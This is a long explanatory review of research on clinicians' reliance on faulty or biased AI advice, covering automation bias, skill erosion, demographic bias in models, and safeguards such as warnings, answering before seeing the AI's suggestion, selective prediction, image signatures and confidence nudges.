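The best support comes from a small study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 20 scans, with and without commercial AI software. On half of the scans, the software had wrongly marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

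| Radiologists | Sure there was no aneurysm, without AI | Sure there was no aneurysm, with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| 3 moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| 3 very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the three groups were almost equally sure that these spots were harmless. The false alarms led the inexperienced radiologists to recommend 21 follow-up MRI scans, up from nine, but had no overall effect on the very experienced group. Because the groups started from nearly the same level, a difference in unaided accuracy can't easily explain this result, though it might explain the one in the mammography experiment. A specialist who has seen hundreds of vessel loops can presumably recognise one whatever the software has marked.

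Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms. Many of the radiologists assumed that the software rarely missed an aneurysm, so experience might have protected them less against misses. Two radiologists also said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it, and experience can't prevent unnecessary scans ordered for that reason.

Results from tasks that were new to the clinicians also fit the explanation. Nobody in the fake X-ray study had spent years looking for synthetic images, so their years of practice couldn't have taught them much about detecting fakes. The physicians who believed false labels about an invented disease were also experienced, but they had no experience with that disease.

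Experience, too, seems to give little protection against plausible advice. It made no measurable difference in the intensive care prescribing study, where patients had no agreed correct dose, or in the steering experiment, where the assistant could give reasons for harmful options. In Hedman and colleagues' study, even the most experienced doctors had been right only 56 per cent of the time on the three images with wrong advice. They had also been less sure of their answers on those images than on the others (3.3 against 4.1 on a six-point scale), which may be why their experience protected them so little.

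Jackson and colleagues' review offers some direct evidence that confidence matters. In two studies, clinicians who were less confident in their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's. In another, more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice, though confidence helps only when the first decision is right.

The mammography experiment is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. The very experienced radiologists were doing familiar work and had the images in front of them, but they still misjudged most of the cases in which the advice was wrong. Perhaps this is because BI-RADS categories are a matter of degree, so a suggestion one category too high may look reasonable even to a specialist. But if we judge how plausible an error was by whether experts followed it, the explanation can fit any result.

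None of these studies compared experienced and inexperienced clinicians who were equally confident and equally accurate before seeing the advice. A proper test would need that comparison, which requires recording each clinician's initial answer and confidence. If both groups then followed faulty advice equally often, experience would protect clinicians mainly by making them sure of correct answers. If experienced clinicians still followed it less often, they would have some further ability to recognise bad advice.

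### Whether regular AI use erodes skill

If experience protects clinicians by letting them reach their own answer, anything that weakens their unaided skill would also weaken that protection. A 2025 colonoscopy study suggests that routine use of AI might do this. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Sánchez reports that the rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 per cent before doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

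That means about one-fifth fewer examinations found an adenoma, which would matter to patients if AI caused the drop. But the study only compared two periods, and other things could have changed between them, such as doctors' workload or the mix of patients. If doctors preferred to use AI for patients who seemed likely to have growths, the examinations without AI would have had fewer to find. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof that AI erodes skill, and says the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such an effect is.

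Even if AI caused the whole fall, doctors may still be able to recognise an adenoma but have become used to waiting for the software to flag one, and so searched less actively when it was off. Lost vigilance might return within days of working without AI, whereas a lost skill could take months of practice to rebuild. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that doctors may also have picked up the AI's errors, since volunteers kept making an AI's characteristic errors once they were working without it.

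Any loss has to be weighed against what AI adds when it is on. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. If a hospital gained about nine percentage points with AI and lost six without it, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 40 per cent of examinations. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different hospitals and patients, and it assumes that the AI keeps working well. If the software began to miss growths, doctors who had stopped searching for themselves would be less likely to find them.

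Trainees, by contrast, may never develop the skill. Yi and colleagues raise this concern but couldn't test it. Accurate AI advice can also make the problem harder for supervisors to notice. In the Yi study, the gap in accuracy between professors and junior residents shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 3.1 once both had AI, so a hospital that looked only at final diagnoses would have seen little difference. But when they overruled the AI, the professors' final answer was right in 11 of 26 cases and the junior residents' in 8 of 48.

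## How patient characteristics shape faulty advice and its influence

The harm that faulty advice does may depend on the patient as well as on the clinician. An AI system can make more mistakes about some patients than about others. Clinicians can also be readier to accept the same mistake about some patients. An invented example, which assumes that the clinicians would have been right on their own, separates the two effects:

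| Invented example | Advice that is wrong | Wrong advice followed | Wrong decisions per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Older patients, if the model is worse for them | 20% | 40% | 8 |
| Older patients, if clinicians are readier to follow | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Older patients, if both are true | 20% | 80% | 16 |

If a hospital saw eight wrong decisions per 100 older patients, it would need to know whether the model was giving wrong advice too often or clinicians were accepting it too readily. The answer would determine whether to improve the model or change clinicians' habits. Most research concerns the model's mistakes, and hardly any tests whether clinicians accept the same wrong advice more readily for some patients than for others.

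### Which patients models misjudge

Models can learn bias from the records used to train them. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens gives the example of heart failure in women. If doctors have often missed it, the records will show too few cases, and a model may learn that being female lowers the risk. The programme described earlier, which judged illness by past spending, made a similar error with Black patients.

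The evidence for LLMs is mixed. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups. In another, GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. These findings are compatible, because a model can give two patients the same diagnosis but recommend fewer tests for one of them.

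*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that about 66 per cent of models' valid decisions in a series of tests disadvantaged the marginalised group, compared with the 50 per cent expected from an unbiased model. In one test, ChatGPT-4o had to judge which of two patients would stick to treatment. It chose John, who was white, over Marcus, who was Black, although it was given no information about how either behaved. Forced choices like this probably exaggerate the problem, because a model in ordinary use can answer that it doesn't have enough information.

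These studies tested models without clinicians, so they can't show how much of the bias would survive a doctor's review.

### Pneumonia for everyone over 80

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how clinicians respond to a systematically biased AI model, in an experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) were present, and then chose treatments.

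Participants saw the first two cases without AI, as a baseline. In the next six, they also saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. Three of these cases used a standard, reasonably accurate model, and three used one that the experimenters had deliberately biased. In the remaining case, an invented colleague gave correct advice.

The trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three kinds of bias. One model always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third always gave a high score for COPD if the experimenters had applied a certain filter to the X-ray, regardless of the patient's characteristics. Each participant saw only one kind of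 bias, and the standard model scored the other two diagnoses.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition:

| Advice shown | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 |

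The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy nearly four times as much as the standard model raised it. If these figures are averages across all three diagnoses, accuracy on the one biased diagnosis must have fallen even more.

Clinicians' treatment choices were also less accurate with the biased model. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, they chose the correct treatment 70.3 per cent of the time without AI and 55.1 per cent of the time with the biased model, whether or not they saw explanations. This fall of about 15 points is larger than the fall in diagnostic accuracy, perhaps because one false diagnosis was enough to make an otherwise correct treatment plan wrong.

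The Hospitalist reports that most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, so the added errors were mainly diagnoses of conditions that patients didn't have. This is expected because all three biases pushed scores up. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the bias in Wiens's example, where the model would score a woman with heart failure too low. To catch that error, a clinician would have to notice a missing warning, and the studies of chatbot text suggest that clinicians often overlook omissions.

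This experiment addresses the first question because it measures what happens to patients when a model is wrong about them. It can't show whether clinicians believed a false pneumonia score more readily because the patient was 85. They may well have, since pneumonia is common in old age. Heart failure is also common in people with obesity, so both errors would have looked plausible. Errors linked to the filter had no such clinical basis and would make a useful comparison, but the 11.3-point average combines all three biases.

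The participants completed an online survey that involved no real patients. They were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and none were radiologists, who might have gotten more information from the X-rays. However, hospital physicians and their colleagues are the people who would treat such patients in practice.

### What the heatmap could have revealed

US regulators have encouraged developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians can review it before acting. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 226 participants to see heatmaps with the model's scores, while the other 231 saw only the scores. A heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model's score.

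When the standard model gave a high score for pneumonia, its heatmap highlighted relevant areas of the lung. The researchers had trained the age-biased model to estimate age but presented its output as a pneumonia score. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a clinician who understood this heatmap had good reason to ignore the score.

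To reach that conclusion, the clinician has to notice that the coloured area is bone and know that the colours mark what influenced the score, not where the disease is. They then have to realise that bone shows a patient's age but not an infection, discard the score and return to their own assessment. If they miss any of these steps, the wrong score still influences them. A clinician in a hurry might see a bright patch on an X-ray next to the word "pneumonia" and take it as confirmation.

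AuntMinnie reports that 66.7 per cent of participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so they may have taken a strange heatmap for a technical quirk. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggest that clinicians need more training with heatmaps and that a picture may be a poor way to describe a model's reasoning. The experiment didn't test which of these explanations mattered most.

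With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of accuracy (2.2 from the rounded figures in the table), which was not statistically significant. With the standard model, they added 1.5 points. Explanations that exposed bias should have helped far more with the biased model, but the two gains were similarly small. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had designed the biased heatmaps to be obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

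Real bias would usually be harder to see. In this experiment, a heatmap appeared only when the score was 50 or higher, so a model that underestimated heart failure in women would often have produced no heatmap. A biased model could also produce a sensible heatmap, for example if it based its predictions on the heart in every patient but underestimated the risk in women.

The Michigan researchers suggest that explanations in words might do better, but Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points if people saw only its answer and confidence, by 15.3 if they also saw a heatmap, and by 21.1 if they read an LLM's explanation. The 153 primary care physicians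 in a separate, harder task resisted wrong advice much better when it came with written explanations.

When an LLM explains a diagnosis that another model has already made, it generates reasons to support that diagnosis. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves, which was a plausible reason for the wrong answer. Such an explanation would be unlikely to reveal that the diagnosis had depended on the patient's age.

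### How much bias cancels the benefit

The results from the Michigan experiment make it possible to estimate how common biased advice must be before clinicians would do better without the AI. Setting the net-effect formula introduced earlier to zero gives

**break-even share of biased advice = gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20**

The AI lowers average accuracy if more than about a fifth of cases come with biased advice. In the experiment, half of the AI-assisted cases had biased advice. With explanations, that threshold is 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1), or about a third, but I wouldn't put much weight on the improvement because the explanations' effect on biased advice could be due to chance.

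For a model biased by age, the share of biased advice depends on how many old people a ward treats. Suppose the model is biased for everyone aged 80 or over and standard for everyone else, and clinicians make 1,000 diagnostic judgements on each of two wards:

| Hypothetical ward | Patients under 80 | Patients aged 80 or over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% aged 80 or over | 26 more right | 11 fewer right | 15 more right |
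| 40% aged 80 or over | 17 more right | 45 fewer right | 28 fewer right |

The same software helps on one ward and does harm on the other. Even where it helps overall, accuracy falls for the oldest patients and rises for everyone else. A hospital that checked only its average accuracy would conclude that the software was working. Clinicians might not notice the problem from their own patients either, since the experiments with an invented disease found that people can keep believing false labels even when outcomes contradict them.

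The break-even share depends on several assumptions:

- Clinicians would follow biased advice as often when it is rare as they did when it made up half the cases.
- Every patient in the affected group would suffer the same loss. In reality, the biased model would be right about an 80-year-old who did have pneumonia.
- A "biased" case means one in which a single diagnosis out of three was biased. A model that was wrong about all three could do more damage and would reach break-even sooner.
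- All errors matter equally.
- The baseline cases were as difficult as the cases with AI advice.

The break-even share is also sensitive to the small gain from the standard model. If the true gain were half as large, the share would fall from 20 to about 11 per cent. A better model than the one in the experiment would raise the share.

### Police or medical help

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) varied race and religion in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

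For each participant, the experimenters randomly described the man in each emergency as Caucasian or African-American, and either as Muslim or with no mention of religion. One group of participants received no AI advice. The others received advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. The experimenters had created this bias by training GPT-2, an early LLM, on only 2,000 short example sentences.

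The wording of the advice also varied. Some participants saw a command, such as advice from the model to call for police help. Others saw only a flag for risk of violence when the command would have been to call for police help, and no flag when it would have been to call for medical help.

The table shows the odds ratios for clinicians calling the police, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

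| Advice | African-American compared with Caucasian | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | Police advised compared with not advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | |
| Unbiased command | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Biased command | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
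| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Without AI, the clinicians showed no sign of bias against African-American or Muslim men. When AI gave them biased commands, they called the police on both groups more often. If they had called the police on 40 per cent of Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 51 per cent of African-American men. They followed the biased model's commands as readily as the unbiased model's, and clinical expertise did not significantly protect them.

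Flags had much less influence. On average, clinicians who saw biased flags did not follow them, and their decisions stayed roughly even between groups. Adam and colleagues suggest that flags leave people more room to use their own judgement. However, clinicians also followed the unbiased model less closely when it used flags.

The evidence for using flags instead of commands is stronger for religion than for race. A rough comparison of the published intervals suggests that the gap between biased commands and biased flags is too large to be due to chance for Muslim men (1.49 for commands, 0.79 for flags), but could easily be due to chance for African-American men (1.54 for commands, 1.12 for flags).

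Like the Michigan experiment, this one mainly addresses the first question, because the biased model gave different advice about different men and clinicians' decisions reflected the difference. The group given unbiased commands also provides weak evidence on the second. That model was equally likely to suggest calling the police for every group of men, so if clinicians had followed this suggestion more readily for African-American men, they would probably have called the police on them more often. If anything, they called the police on them less often.

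That is only partly reassuring. The summaries stated each man's race, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, a voice or a photograph might have triggered biases that these descriptions did not. Clinicians who read the word "African-American" in a study may also take extra care to be fair. And although choosing between police and medical help resembles deciding whether to restrain a patient or call hospital security, it isn't a diagnosis.

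### Equal accuracy but unequal benefit

Fixing the model's bias doesn't guarantee that patients benefit equally. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) recruited physicians from 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, to diagnose skin diseases from single photographs. The physicians listed up to three possible diseases per image, then saw an AI's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

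Without AI, dermatologists had the correct disease on their lists for 38 per cent of images, and primary care physicians for 19 per cent. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin, and the gap was seven points for primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients. Many skin diseases look different on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically a red or pink bullseye on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin.

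The standard version of the AI was right for 47 per cent of images, with very similar accuracy across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, it raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27 to 36 per cent for dermatologists and from 13 to 22 per cent for primary care physicians. But it widened the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The gap did not widen significantly for dermatologists.

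Patients with dark skin still benefited, because the average gain of nine points was large enough to leave a smaller gain on dark skin. But it seems odd that the gap between light and dark skin widened. The AI was about equally accurate on both, so the gap would have nearly disappeared if the primary care physicians had adopted every suggestion. They must have been better at choosing among its suggestions on light skin. Groh and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

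Physicians used advice of equal quality differently for different patients, which bears on the second question. But this doesn't show that they followed wrong advice more readily for patients with dark skin, because Groh and colleagues report the effect of wrong suggestions for all skin tones together. That effect was small, with accuracy falling by 1.2 points in both groups, which could be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

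Primary care physicians' leading diagnoses were right for only about 14 per cent of images, so losing the right answer on 2 in every 100 images could mean losing about one in seven of their right answers. Even that is far below the 54 per cent in the Swedish eardrum experiment. The physicians could add the AI's suggestion without giving up their own diagnosis, and they learned the correct answer after every image, both of which may have limited the loss.

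Xu and colleagues, however, report that AI assistance reduced disparities in diagnosis between light and dark skin. They used models designed or checked for similar accuracy on both. Among members of the public judging moles, the gap fell from 3.3 to 1.7 percentage points, but both estimates are uncertain, so the true change could be much smaller or larger.

The difference from Groh and colleagues' result may be due to how accurate the AI was. Physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment could expect correct advice in about 79 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent from Groh and colleagues' standard model. If an AI is usually right, and equally so for each patient group, physicians who follow it without much scrutiny will have more similar accuracy across the groups. The experiments also used different diseases and participants, so this is only one possible explanation.

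### The same advice for different patients

To answer the second question, researchers would have to give clinicians the same wrong advice about patients who differ only in age, sex, race or severity of illness. No published experiment seems to do this for age, sex or race. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The script was always the same, but half of the physicians saw a white man and the other half saw a Black woman.

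The physicians answered four questions about the patient's risk and treatment, and could change each answer after consulting GPT-4. For the first two questions, everyone saw the same GPT-4 answer, which the researchers had generated in advance. For the other two, physicians could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

| Patient in the video | Correct before AI | Correct after AI | Average gain (out of 4 questions) |
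|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 0.72 |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 0.70 |

The gains were almost identical, so there was no sign that physicians followed the advice more readily for one patient than the other. But the advice was mostly right, and people might use good advice equally for all patients while checking bad advice more closely for some than for others. With only 25 physicians per patient and a single case, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large difference. Race and sex changed together, so their effects could have cancelled out. A researcher was also watching, which may have made physicians more careful.

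Records from real clinics cover far more decisions, though not decisions about wrong AI advice. In a July 2026 preprint, *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues analysed 2.8 million computer alerts that 512 clinicians in New York had received for 258,254 patients. Clinicians acted on 14.65 per cent of them. After accounting for the alert and clinician, the researchers found no significant relationship between the patient's race and whether the clinician acted.

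In the analysis that separated the kind of alert from the response to it, clinicians had about 6 per cent lower odds of acting on alerts about women, which would mean acting on roughly 14 alerts in 100 instead of 15. Differences between groups in the kinds of alerts were much larger. For example, Black patients were less than half as likely as white patients to have a medication alert instead of one about preventive care. Some of this may reflect real medical differences, but it suggests that which advice is shown can matter more than how readily clinicians follow it.

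Age has received even less attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about painkillers that are unsuitable for patients with certain gene variants. The median age was 56 for patients whose alerts clinicians overrode and 55 for the rest, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter much. Clinicians' responses did not differ significantly by sex or race, but the result for race is almost uninformative because about 97 per cent of the alerts concerned white patients.

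The evidence on severity is indirect. Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis system gave worse advice in complex cases, and clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot seemed worse at sensing bad advice in difficult cases, but difficult cases are not necessarily severe. Clinicians may check advice more carefully when a patient is critically ill, or they may have less time to do so.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could use Goh and colleagues' design and would only need to plant an error in the prepared answer and recruit many more physicians. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who follow wrong advice, they would need nearly 400 physicians per group if each made one decision.

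The results would be harder to interpret for some characteristics than for others. If doctors accepted a false diagnosis of pneumonia more often for an 85-year-old than for a 45-year-old with the same X-ray, they might be reasoning sensibly, because age changes the odds of pneumonia. Varying a characteristic with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as religion, would give a clearer test of prejudice.

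## What reduces reliance on wrong advice

A safeguard against faulty advice can act before clinicians see the advice, while they read it or after they have decided. In each case, the main risk is that making clinicians warier also leads them to reject more good advice, which can make the safeguard backfire, as the earlier arithmetic on deferring to AI showed. Few tests of safeguards measure how often clinicians reject both good and faulty advice, although a fair test has to.

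### Warnings before the task

The simplest safeguard is a sentence shown on the screen before work starts. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments with the tissue-image task described earlier, in which a supposed AI was wrong about every image of one type and right about the rest. The participants were 175 university students in the first experiment and 198 and 243 online volunteers in the second and third. The researchers did not recruit clinicians.

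In the first experiment, some students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third group read nothing about accuracy. In the other two experiments, some volunteers read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of image that the AI always got wrong, first with its advice and then without it.

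| Experiment and message | Errors with AI advice | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no message | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Students who read about the error rate made fewer than half as many errors with the AI as students who read nothing. Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise the risk of error instead of accuracy, but the evidence for that is weak. The gap between the error and accuracy framings (13 against 20 per cent) could easily be due to chance. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted phase.

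The general warning also had mixed results. It cut errors by almost half in the second experiment, but the same wording made hardly any difference in the third while the AI was on. Warned volunteers in the third experiment made fewer errors after the AI was switched off, though this difference could be due to chance. A hospital could add such a warning at very little cost, but it couldn't be sure the warning would reduce errors.

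With the warnings, participants did just as well on the images that the AI labelled correctly. But the task was easy, and people could sort nearly all the images by themselves, so ignoring good advice did not make them less accurate. A family doctor looking at an unusual rash may need the AI's help, and a warning that made the doctor ignore it could do harm.

### Answering before the advice appears

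Clinicians who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, which should reduce anchoring, but recording an answer first takes time.

Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) explored that objection in *If I Had All the Time in the World* with eight ophthalmologists at a Danish hospital. The hospital's software checks each image for two signs of diabetic eye disease and labels it green, yellow or red. It can't detect other diseases, and one doctor recalled a green label on an image that showed a large tumour. Yet when all of a patient's images were green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each image instead of about 15.

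The researchers then designed a prototype that hid the labels until the doctor had entered a diagnosis. If the doctor found nothing and the AI found something, the software showed the AI's finding and let the doctor reconsider. If the doctor found something, they had to write down their reasons before seeing the AI's result.

Six ophthalmologists tried it. Three expected it to make their diagnoses more accurate but slower, and the other three doubted that their accuracy could improve. Their patients wait at the hospital for the results, and the doctor has an hour to finish each screening. With ten images per patient, going from 5 seconds an image back to 15 would add about 100 seconds for each patient with only green labels, or 50 minutes for 30 such patients. This would delay results, but in the extra time a doctor might notice a tumour that the software can't detect.

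These were interviews about a prototype, so they can show why doctors might resist the procedure but not whether it works. Bach and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's result took no longer than those who saw it at once, but they agreed with the AI less often and found it less helpful. Agreement fell whether the AI was right or wrong, so the procedure made radiologists more independent but no better at recognising errors.

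Clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's in two of the experiments with the most reassuring results, the study of skin diseases across skin tones and the London intensive care simulation. Both differ from the less reassuring experiments in too many other ways to show that answering first made the difference. Answering first also suits some kinds of AI better than others. A radiologist can easily write "no fracture" before seeing the software's mark, but many doctors open a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Writing a clinical note before reading the AI scribe's draft would defeat the purpose of the scribe.

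One of the Danish doctors liked the idea of using the procedure periodically to stay alert during long sessions. That would take much less time, but Bach and colleagues didn't test it.

### Withholding doubtful advice

If an AI system can detect when its advice is likely to be wrong, it can hide that advice and leave the decision to the clinician. Engineers call this selective prediction. They have mostly evaluated it in simulations, where they assume that clinicians who receive no advice will decide exactly as they would if the hospital had no AI.

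In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. As in the Michigan team's earlier experiment on biased models, the patients had acute respiratory failure, and an AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. In three of the six cases, at least one of the AI's scores was potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong.

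One group saw every score. For the other, the software replaced the potentially harmful scores with a message that the model "defers to you" and still displayed the rest. The table covers only the conditions with potentially harmful scores:

| Clinicians' treatment decisions | No AI | Harmful scores shown | Harmful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
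| Needed treatments left out (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians left out 31 when they had no AI and 42 when the AI withheld its score. Clinicians who saw the harmful scores left out almost as many, so withholding was no worse than showing them.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the omissions. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. All of them had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this, but they could still have been influenced. The scores that remained on the screen may also have drawn their attention. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and may forget that the patient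 could have pneumonia too.

An exploratory comparison somewhat supports the first reason. With scores withheld, omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support software in practice, but by only two points among those who had. Experienced users may have understood the message better. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience with software may not explain the difference. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed to later omissions.

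These omissions could be dangerous, because delaying antibiotics for severe pneumonia may do more harm than giving them to someone who doesn't need them. Hiding all three scores whenever one is doubtful might help. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from inaccurate AI. They did not test this approach with clinicians.

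The experiment also favoured selective prediction because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They could therefore hide every wrong score, and only about 11 per cent of the hidden scores were right. A working system has to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would hide more correct scores and show wrong ones when its confidence was high. For example, a model that had learned to diagnose pneumonia in everyone over 80 might make those errors with high confidence.

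### Signatures and watermarks on images

Forged scans need a different safeguard, since radiologists miss many of them even when they know that forgeries are present. Software can check scans for changes if the scanner adds a digital signature. The scanner uses a secret key to calculate a code from the image file, and the hospital's software later checks the code against the file with a matching public key. The check fails if even one pixel has changed since the scanner signed the file.

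A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the scanner signed it. It can't reveal tampering before the signing or prove that the scan belongs to the right patient. Older scanners may not sign their images. Ordinary processing, such as compressing a file to send it to another hospital, can also invalidate the signature.

These harmless failures matter because forgeries are presumably rare. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is fake, as in the earlier hypothetical example, and that signatures expose every fake but also fail for one genuine image in 1,000. Of a million images, the software would flag 100 fakes and about 1,000 genuine scans, so roughly one flag in 11 would be correct. When radiologists judge by eye, only 3 flags in 10,000 would be correct. Staff could settle most of the software's flags by fetching the original file from the scanner, but with so many false warnings,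 they may start to dismiss them without checking.

Watermarks instead mark the fakes. The company that makes an image generator builds a hidden pattern into every picture the generator produces, and software can detect that pattern. European law now requires something similar. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, companies whose generators were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rule on marking synthetic content.

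Checking for a watermark may catch a careless fraudster who asks a commercial chatbot for an X-ray of a broken wrist, but it won't stop a forger who removes the watermark or trains a private model to add tumours to real scans. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that an image is genuine.

None of the forgery experiments described earlier included signatures or watermarks, so it is not known how radiologists would respond when a scan that looks normal fails the check. Neither method helps against steered advice, because the scan and the notes are genuine.

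### A nudge beside the advice

Other safeguards work while the clinician reads the advice. Explanations are the most familiar, but they did little to help clinicians recognize the biased model in the Michigan experiment. A newer approach shows clinicians how much to trust each recommendation.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to their trial of planted chatbot errors. The 72 physicians, all trained in using LLMs, each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

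According to its entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the trial required participants to be registered doctors in Pakistan with at least ten hours of LLM training, including practice in evaluating what a model writes. They worked in a supervised session of about 75 minutes. The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance instead of having participants chat with the model, so differences in prompting skill couldn't affect the result.

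Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a nudge with two parts. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a traffic light. Three LLMs from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) had rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

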